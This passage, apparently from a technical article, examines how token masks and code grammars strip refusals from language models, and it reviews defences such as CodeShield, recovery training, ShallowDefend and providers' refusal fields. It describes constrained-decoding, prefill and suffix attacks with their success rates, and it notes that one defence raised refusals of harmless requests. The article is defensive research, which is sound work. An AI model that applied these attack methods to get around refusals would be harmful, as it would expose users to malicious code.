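A code grammar removes the first choice. If the model still ranks the other two in this order, the best remaining reply is harmless.

Zhang and colleagues built the training data in five steps:

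1. They used a language model to find malicious coding requests in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. This gave 744 requests, and a second model wrote variations to bring the total to 2,000.
2. The second model also wrote a prose refusal for each request.
3. The model they wanted to train answered each request under a code grammar, which supplied the harmful code.
4. For each request, they drew five programs at random from OpenCodeInstruct, a large dataset of programming tasks.
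5. They paired each of the five programs with the refusal, marking the refusal as better, and with the harmful code, marking the program as better.

This makes ten pairs per request, or 20,000 in all. The random programs are harmless because they have nothing to do with the request. GPT-5's do-nothing `pass` statements were easy to ban, but the random programs vary in structure, so a grammar that banned them would have to exclude many structures that malicious programs also need.

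### Why refusals alone may not be enough

CodeShield uses direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of training on pairs of replies mentioned earlier. For a request $x$ with a better reply $y^+$ and a worse reply $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\big), \qquad s(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the original and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The score $s$ measures how much more probable a reply has become since training began. At the start both scores are zero, so the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The loss falls as the better reply's score increases relative to the worse one's.

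The formula contains no mask, yet the choice of pairs affects what the model writes under one. Suppose a model refuses a malicious request 90% of the time and otherwise writes code, of which 98% is harmful. The table compares two possible outcomes of training, with invented figures:

| Model | Refusal | Harmless code | Harmful code | Harmful share under a code grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.900 | 0.00200 | 0.09800 | 98% |
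| Code of every kind becomes rarer | 0.999 | 0.00002 | 0.00098 | 98% |
| Harmless code also overtakes harmful code | 0.999 | 0.00095 | 0.00005 | 5% |

Ordinary safety training pairs refusals with harmful replies. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the change in the second row reduces the loss on such a pair from 0.69 to 0.49. The model in that row looks very safe without a mask, but a code grammar brings the share of harmful replies back to 98%.

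CodeShield's pairs of harmless and harmful code prevent this shortcut. Making all code rarer lowers both scores equally, so the loss on these pairs stays at 0.69. It falls only if harmless code gains on harmful code, and in the third row it reaches 0.41. (The last column ignores the distortion from masking one token at a time, which can change the order of whole outputs. A correct ranking is therefore not a guarantee.)

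### Results under a Python grammar

Zhang and colleagues tested CodeShield on three models and compared it with DPO on refusals and harmful code alone. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the RMCBench and MalwareBench requests used in the original experiment.

| Model | Decoding | No further training | Prose refusals only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Free | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
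| | Python grammar | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Free | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| | Python grammar | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Free | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| | Python grammar | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B closely match the invented example. Training on prose refusals made the model much safer in free decoding, but lowered its rate of unsafe output under the grammar by only about six points. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this result that such training is largely ineffective when the model can't respond in prose.

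The other two models don't fit that conclusion so well. Prose-only training lowered Llama 3's rate under the grammar by 20 points. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 39 points, about as much as in free decoding, so training on refusals must have changed which programs Qwen2.5-7B wrote as well as how often it wrote code. The paper doesn't explain why the models differ. After prose-only training, both still produced harmful output for nearly half of the requests under the grammar.

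Under the grammar, CodeShield's attack success rate is 39 to 72 percentage points lower than that of prose-only training. On the stricter measure, which counts only code that does what the request asked, the rates are 2% to 3% for CodeShield and 24% to 45% for prose-only training. The exact rates are less certain than the gap, because the judging model's labels differed from those of human raters on 13% of a sample, which is more than CodeShield's attack success rate.

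Oddly, Qwen2.5-7B was safer with the grammar than without it after CodeShield training, possibly because it learned less about replies that mix prose and code. The harmful examples in training came from grammar-constrained output, so they were bare code, whereas a free reply might introduce the program with a sentence.

### Costs and changing grammars

Further training can make a model worse at ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues therefore added 40,000 normal coding tasks to the training data, then tested the models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The table shows the average share of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

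| Model | No further training | Prose refusals only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 44.9% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.7% | 45.2% | 46.9% |

The paper calls the drop in scores acceptable, which is fair for the Qwen models. But Llama 3 lost almost seven points, or about an eighth of the problems it used to solve. Prose-only training lowered every model's score more, so the harmless programs probably didn't cause the drop. The extra coding tasks may explain why Qwen2.5-7B improved, and may also have hidden some of the damage in the other models.

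Both tests use ordinary programming exercises, so they don't measure how often a trained model gives unrelated code in response to a legitimate request that sounds malicious, such as one for a security tool.

The next test allowed the grammar to change. For each malicious request, another model read the output and rewrote the grammar to exclude the kind of harmless code in that output, for up to ten rounds. Across the three models and two benchmarks, the attack success rate changed by between −1.7 and +5.3 points, and the highest rate was 12.6%. This supports the idea that varied responses are hard to ban. But the test scored only the last round's output, and a person who kept the most harmful output from any round would have succeeded more often.

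A test on the two Qwen models, with one to ten harmless programs per request, also suggests that variety helps. Attack success tended to fall as the number of programs rose, and coding scores hardly changed. But more programs also mean more training pairs, so variety may not be the only reason for the drop.

### Where CodeShield may not work

The three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and CodeShield covers only code. The tests on C++ and Java grammars measured the attack on models without CodeShield training. The same principle could apply to JSON, with harmless but irrelevant field values as the second choice, though that would need its own training data and tests.

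The method also works only if the constraint permits a harmless output. A general Python grammar permits an enormous number of harmless programs, but if a closed list contains only harmful options, the model will produce a harmful output however it ranks them.

Another drawback is that the model gives the user unrelated code without any warning, because the harmless programs come from a dataset with no added explanation. Someone with a legitimate request might receive a program that sorts a list and have to work out why. An automated system might simply run it. A prose refusal is more honest, because the user knows that the model has declined.

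A comment in the code could tell the user that the model is declining the request. Zhang and colleagues decided against training the model to rely on refusal comments, because a grammar can forbid them. That is a good reason not to make a comment the only safe response, but the model could still be trained to prefer a prose refusal, then harmless code with a comment that declines the request, then harmless code alone. Zhang and colleagues did not test this ranking. If the developer controls the format, a separate field for refusals is simpler.

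### Recovering from a bad beginning

Other methods train a model to return to a refusal after harmful text has appeared. They were designed for prefills and similar attacks, and their published tests do not use a token mask.

Qi and colleagues developed one such method after finding that safety training mainly affected the opening of a reply. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to write the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half of the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The full loss is

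$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The second term covers harmless requests $x'$, paired with the original model's own replies $y'$, so that the model keeps answering them as before. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

The training texts switch abruptly from answering to declining. For the harmless question about two strangers, an equivalent text would be "A is more honest because he I can't tell from this description." Ordinary safety data rarely includes such texts.

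After this training, the model's predictions differed from the base model's much further into harmful answers. The attack success rate also fell in several tests on the HEx-PHI requests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

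The improvement was greatest for harmful openings, which the training data contained. The other two results show that it extended to attacks outside that data, though less completely. General quality fell slightly, with the trained model winning 49.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model's replies, down from 51.8%. Further training on harmful examples could still undo much of the protection.

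How much recovery training helps under a constraint would depend on where the model can write prose. If a schema fixes the first few fields and then allows free text, the model could recover there. Under a code grammar, it would have to recover in a comment or a quoted string, which it did not learn to do from the training texts.

Recovery training also has the problem shown in the earlier calculation. It makes a prose refusal more probable than a harmful continuation, but doesn't directly train the model to prefer harmless code to harmful code. Once a mask bans the refusal, harmful code may be as probable relative to harmless code as it was before training. Some of the training might still carry over, as it did when Qwen2.5-7B learned from prose refusals alone.

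### Recovering at any position

Lyu and colleagues found that a model trained to recover from harmful openings still often failed when they placed harmful text in the middle of a refusal. Their method, adversarial safety alignment, searches for the points where the model is most likely to fail and trains it at those points.

For each request, they chose 32 random positions in a refusal. At each position, they cut off the rest of the refusal and added 50 tokens from a harmful answer. They then scored each text by the difference

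$$\Phi = H - R$$

where $H$ is the average log-probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer. $R$ is the same average for whichever of four refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", the model finds most probable. Suppose that at one position the typical token probability is 0.6 for the harmful continuation and 0.1 for the best refusal phrase. Then $\Phi$ is $\ln 6$, or about 1.8. At another position, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, it is about 0.2. The method trains the model to write the refusal from the first position, where it is more likely to continue the harmful answer.

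The table compares this with training on harmful openings alone. Each cell gives the attack success rates for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Model | Training | Passage inside a refusal | Passage at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful openings | 18.4% / 34.3% | 3.8% / 20.9% |
| | Worst position | 2.7% / 5.9% | 6.5% / 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful openings | 18.3% / 35.3% | 1.3% / 29.0% |
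| | Worst position | 1.9% / 10.4% | 1.6% / 23.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmful openings | 13.2% / 24.8% | 7.1% / 22.6% |
| | Worst position | 0.3% / 6.6% | 13.8% / 29.2% |

Training at the worst position greatly improved recovery inside a refusal in all three models. Results were mixed at the start of a reply, where Gemma 2 did worse with passages of both lengths despite improving inside a refusal.

The scoring makes it hard to tell from these rates how often the model produced harmful output. Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. A harmless change of subject would therefore count as a successful attack, while a refusal phrase followed by harmful instructions would not. Because the training taught the model to write refusals, it may have improved this score more than safety.

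A separate test with HarmBench, a public benchmark with its own scoring method, provides better evidence. On 200 harmful requests, attacks that add an optimised string succeeded 34.5% of the time against the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and 2.5% of the time after training. Attacks in which another model rewrites the request rarely succeeded before training, and training reduced their success rate further.

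Like the method of Qi and colleagues, this one trains the model to return to a prose refusal, which a code grammar would block. But its search for weak positions could help CodeShield, which trains on complete programs and so doesn't directly teach a model what to do after it has written the first lines of a harmful one. Researchers could place harmful lines inside a harmless program, find the position from which the model is most likely to continue them, and train it to finish with harmless code, which the grammar would allow.

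### Putting the decision first

A short stretch of text can determine the rest of a reply, and *ShallowDefend* uses that stretch for an explicit decision. The model first writes a line about the user's intent, then a line with the label COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. The method is meant for conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several messages that look innocent on their own.

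Training uses scripted conversations, half of them harmful. The model writes 16 responses to the last message of each conversation, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. In the simpler version of the method, a fixed rule gives a response one point if the label is correct and the reply is not empty. Without the second condition, the model could earn the point by writing only REFUSE. No person or other model has to judge the reply. The table shows the results for this version, with safety averaged over five sets of conversations. XSTest and XSB measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

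| Model | Version | Safe replies | Refused on XSTest | Refused on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| | Format requested in the prompt | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| | Trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| | Format requested in the prompt | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| | Trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

With the same data, the best of six other training methods reached 86.3% safe replies on Llama and 85.7% on Qwen. *ShallowDefend* describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, but both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB. Part of the gain in safety may therefore come from the models refusing more requests that merely sound dangerous.

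The decision line seems to matter. In a version trained with another model as the judge, removing this line lowered safety on all five sets. Without it, the model did worse than the original Llama on conversations written by human attackers, even though it still wrote about the user's intent. Removing the intent line instead lowered safety much less.

One experiment comes close to imposing a constraint. The researchers replaced the model's own assessment and decision with fixed text ending in a label they chose, then let the model write the reply. When they forced REFUSE, even the untrained models gave safe replies every time. When they forced COMPLY, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained models remained far safer than the untrained ones. The trained Llama from the table did about as well as when it chose the label itself.

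The trained models' safety did not depend entirely on being able to write REFUSE. A schema whose decision field allowed only COMPLY would force the label in the same way as this experiment did. But the replies here were free text, so the models could still refuse after the forced label. The experiment doesn't show what they would have written if the reply also had to be code.

The protection also weakened when the researchers followed a forced REFUSE with the first tokens of a harmful reply. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama resisted short passages well, but the trained Qwen did only slightly better than the untrained one. *ShallowDefend* treats this as outside its scope because it assumes that an attacker controls only the user's messages, whereas someone who can also set the grammar has more control.

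A developer could still use the idea in a structured output by adding a field before the answer that allows either label. The constraint would then let the model decline, and the label would become part of the context for the answer. If the answer had to be code, the model would also need to know what to write after REFUSE, which CodeShield teaches. The developer's program could also discard the answer whenever the label is REFUSE, so that the user's safety would not depend on what the model wrote after the label.

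## How can a provider preserve refusals in structured outputs?

The company that serves a model also applies the mask, so it can let a refusal bypass the schema. OpenAI has done this since August 2024, when it introduced Structured Outputs, its service for enforcing a developer's schema.

### OpenAI's refusal field

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), a response can include a text field named `refusal`, separate from the field that normally holds the JSON. In the sample response, `refusal` contains "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request." and there is no JSON. A program can check for the `refusal` field instead of searching the output for phrases that sound like a refusal.

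A schema for a calendar entry has no place for a refusal, so OpenAI exempts refusals from the schema. In its current guide, OpenAI warns that a refusal may not follow the schema. The JSON may also be incomplete if the reply reaches its length limit or a content filter stops it. In all other cases, the output should match the schema, though its values may still be wrong.

The sample refusal has the finish reason "stop", the same as a complete answer, so a program has to check the `refusal` field. The 2024 announcement describes this field once as text and once as a true-or-false value, but the sample response and the code in the current guide both treat it as text.

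OpenAI promises that the model can still refuse and that software can detect the refusal, but not that the model will refuse as often with a schema as without one. In the malicious-code experiment described earlier, a Python grammar made GPT-5 produce harmful output more often. The experiment didn't use a JSON schema, so it doesn't measure how well the refusal field works.

### How Anthropic and Google report refusals

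Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a public beta of a similar service in November 2025, and the service became generally available in February 2026. When Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the response has the stop reason "refusal". The output might not match the schema because, as Anthropic puts it, the refusal "takes precedence over schema constraints".

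A second guide, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, connects this stop reason with classifiers, separate programs that check for violations of Anthropic's policies. When a classifier stops a reply, the response also includes the policy category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists several recent models with these classifiers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. But when the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text.

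It is unclear whether a model can decline outside a schema's fields. If the schema constrains the model's ordinary text, the model would have to decline inside those fields unless Anthropic lifts the constraint. The rule about precedence suggests that Anthropic does lift it, but that rule describes responses with the stop reason "refusal", which may come only from classifiers. A developer should be ready for refusals both inside and outside the schema.

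Google reports blocked content differently in its two services for developers. In the Gemini API, a blocked prompt or response makes the request fail with error 400 and a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak", according to Google's *Safety settings*. Gemini on Google Cloud returns a block reason for a blocked prompt and the finish reason "SAFETY" for a blocked response, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*.

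| Service | How it signals a refusal or block | What text the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `refusal` field, or a content item of type "refusal" in the Responses API | The refusal |
| Anthropic | Stop reason "refusal", with a category and an explanation | Possibly a partial reply |
| Gemini API | Error 400 with a code | None of the blocked content |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Block reason or finish reason | None of the blocked content |

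Both of Google's guides describe filters around the model but no separate signal for a refusal that Gemini writes itself. Google's API reference describes the response format as enforced and mentions no exception for refusals. A Gemini model with a restrictive schema may therefore be able to refuse only within the schema, if at all, although Google doesn't state this directly.

### What is known about the mechanism

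The mask that OpenAI described in 2024 would rule out any refusal that doesn't fit the schema, so some part of its system must make an exception, but OpenAI doesn't explain how.

Several designs would fit the public description. The grammar could accept either the JSON or a refusal. The model could choose between answering and refusing before the mask starts, or a separate classifier could stop the reply and supply the refusal. The main text of OpenAI's current guide attributes refusals to the model, but a comment in the guide's sample code attributes them to "the OpenAI safety system".

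The design affects which refusals survive. If the model can refuse only before it opens the JSON, it can't leave the schema later, even if it starts to produce something harmful. A classifier could intervene at any point, but only for the kinds of harm it can detect. Researchers could measure how many refusals survive by sending the same harmful requests with and without a schema and comparing the refusal rates, but this wouldn't show which part of the system produced the refusals.

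Anthropic applies its grammar to Claude's direct output but not to its thinking, so the model can reason freely about whether to decline. Anthropic also automatically adds a description of the required format to the prompt, so the model can take the schema into account from the start.

### A schema with a "declined" branch

Developers can also make room for a refusal in the schema itself. Suppose a calendar app sends each incoming message to a model and requires two fields in return, a name and a date. The name can be any text, but the date must have a form such as 2026-10-09. A user then receives the message "Thanks for a lovely dinner!", which doesn't announce any event. The model might produce:

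`{"name":"No event","date":"2026-10-09"}`

The model used the free-text field to decline, but it still had to invent a date. The app treats the output as a normal event and adds an entry called "No event" to the calendar.

A better schema offers a choice between an event and a "declined" branch. These are two valid outputs:

`{"result":{"status":"event","name":"Dinner","date":"2026-10-09"}}`

`{"result":{"status":"declined","reason":"The message announces no event."}}`

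After `"status":"`, the mask permits either `event` or `declined`. If the model picks `declined`, the mask then requires a reason and rules out a name or date. This lets the app distinguish a refusal from an event titled "No event", and the model doesn't have to invent event details.

JSON Schema expresses this choice with the `anyOf` keyword. OpenAI doesn't allow `anyOf` at the top level of a schema, so the choice has to sit inside a field, here "result". Google does the same in a spam example, where a "decision" field contains either the reason a message is spam or a summary of a legitimate message. Anthropic allows at most 16 fields with such a choice across all the enforced schemas in a request.

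The branch lets the model decline, but the model may not use it, just as Llama 3.1 8B rarely chose the refusal option in the earlier test of harmful multiple-choice questions. The developer should explain in the prompt when to use the branch. OpenAI similarly recommends telling the model what to return when the input doesn't suit the task. Even when the model uses the branch, the output may still be unsafe, because the "reason" field accepts free text and could contain harmful instructions.

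### What the calling software must handle

Even with a "declined" branch, the provider may return a refusal outside the schema. The calendar app therefore has to deal with several outcomes:

| What the app receives | What it should do |
|---|---|
| An event | Check the values, then add the entry |
| The "declined" branch | Show the reason and add nothing |
| A refusal outside the schema | Report the refusal and add nothing |
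| JSON cut off by the length limit | Discard it and try again with a higher limit |
| A reply stopped by a filter, or a safety error | Discard any partial output and report the block |

The app should check for a refusal, an error or an early stop before reading the JSON. Otherwise it may treat a refusal as a formatting error and resend the request. Anthropic warns that the same model will usually refuse again, and recommends retrying with another Claude model. This may help when the first refusal was a mistake, but the second model's decision then replaces the first system's refusal.

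A developer who tracks only errors could also miss a sudden rise in refusals. Anthropic returns a refusal with the status code for a successful request, and it marks a refused item in a batch of requests as "succeeded".

Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalization of values from a closed list, so a model whose schema allows "Cannot tell" may return "Cannot Tell". A program that requires an exact match could then fail to recognise that the model has declined. Ignoring case when comparing labels avoids this problem.

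Some developers could leave out the mask and check the format afterwards. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a version of GPT-4o matched complex schemas 93% of the time without constrained decoding. If failures were independent, one retry would raise this to 99.5%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a schema that causes one failure is likely to cause another. But the model could still refuse in prose, and the program would need to recognise the refusal so that it didn't retry it as a failure.

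### Limits and checks on schemas

Providers already limit the schemas they accept. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields, ten levels of nesting and 1,000 values in lists of allowed values. The names and listed values can total 120,000 characters, or about 20,000 English words. This limit does little for safety because a harmful option can fit in one sentence. Anthropic sets its limits to prevent long compilation times and stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds.

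To preserve refusals, a provider could require every closed list to include a label for declining, or add a "declined" branch to every schema. This would prevent some accidental failures, such as the invented calendar entry. But existing software might not recognise the new outputs, and some tasks, such as copying a number from a receipt, rarely need them. The provider would also have to decide what counts as a refusal in formats such as program code.

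A provider can also check the schema for harmful content along with the prompt. Field names, descriptions and labels can contain part of a request. Suppose the prompt is "Fill in the form" and the schema asks for a guest list, a cake flavour and a choice of games. Checking only the prompt would not reveal that the user is planning a birthday party, and a harmful subject could go undetected in the same way.

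Anthropic documents that the system may refuse a request if the schema asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. This rule concerns the model's own reasoning, not dangerous information, but it means that a schema's content can affect whether a request succeeds. It also limits the earlier remedy of putting a reasoning field before the answer.

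A check that reads both the prompt and the schema is better than one that reads only the prompt, but in a published test, such checks still missed most harmful cases. Some constraints, such as the Python grammar in the malicious-code experiment, contain nothing harmful, so a check can detect the harmful purpose only from the prompt.

### Checking the finished output

An output filter checks what the user would receive, so it can work even if the model never had a chance to refuse. However, the amount of harmful output it misses depends on how much the model produces. In the malicious-code experiment, GPT-OSS-120B produced harmful output for 14.8% of the RMCBench requests without a constraint and 66.3% with a grammar. A filter that caught 90% of harmful outputs in both cases would still let harmful output through for 1.5% of requests without the grammar and 6.6% with it, so it would help but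 wouldn't make up for the lost refusals.

Output checks may also work less well on structured text. A filter tested mainly on prose may misclassify code or a long list of fields. If the output is a single label, such as "B", its meaning depends on the question and the list of options, so the filter should receive the prompt and the schema along with the output.

Google's adjustable content filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, although its protections against certain harms, such as content that endangers children, always apply. A developer who uses a restrictive schema with Gemini may have good reason to turn the adjustable filters on, since the schema could block the model's refusals. The Gemini API's filters block content based on the estimated probability that it is harmful, so they may let through something that is unlikely to be harmful but would be very serious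 if it were.

Many apps display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter may act only after the user has seen the first part. Anthropic's sample refusal includes a fragment of text generated before the classifier interrupted. For sensitive tasks, it is safer to show the reply only after the check has finished, although the user then waits longer to see anything.

### Open-weight models

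Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) can leave out all of these measures. The refusal field, schema limits and filters are software around the model, and that person controls the whole generating program, including the mask.

Tools for masking tokens are widely available. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) describes masking as a standard part of systems for running language models, such as XGrammar, Guidance and SGLang. These tools have ordinary uses, such as producing valid JSON or code. Restricting them would make those uses harder and would not remove the copies people already have.

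The effects of safety training are stored in the model's parameters, so training such as CodeShield can protect against some constraints wherever the model runs, at least until someone trains the model further to remove that protection. For a well-intentioned company using an open model, the main risk is adding a schema without noticing that refusals have disappeared. The company can reduce this risk by including a "declined" branch in the schema and checking the outputs itself.

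### Using constraints for protection

Constraints are also commonly used to prevent a model's mistakes, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or supplying arguments of the wrong type. Without full enforcement, these errors remain possible, and Google lists a separate finish reason for a function call that software can't parse.

Dang and Ermon tested constraints on function calls with Dream-7B, an open diffusion model. Their method guarantees that each output fits the required format. On BFCL-Live, a test of function calling, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always took the most probable output, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random. The constraint added less than 5% to the running time. More than a quarter of the calls were still wrong, even though they were in the required format.

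A schema can also restrict what a tool call can express. In OpenAI's 2024 example, a model looks up orders in a database. The schema permits only one table, "orders", and lists the columns the model may retrieve. The model can't use this tool to request the customer table or delete a record. But the schema accepts any text as the column name in a search condition, so the database should check what the user is allowed to see.

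A coding model may also recommend a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker could then publish malicious code under that name. A mask that permits only names from an approved list prevents this. Someone has to keep the list up to date and check each package, because real packages can also be malicious or have security flaws.

The mask may also replace a nonexistent name with a real but unsuitable one, as in the earlier PyTorch example. An error about a missing function might have been less harmful than code that ran and gave the wrong result.

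Valid form also doesn't make an action safe. Suppose the calendar app lets the model delete events, and the model writes:

`{"action":"delete","event":"Dentist"}`

This call is valid whether the user asked to cancel the appointment or only to move it, because the schema constrains only the call's format, which doesn't include the user's intention. The app could ask the user to confirm the deletion, or keep deleted events for a few days so that the user can restore them.
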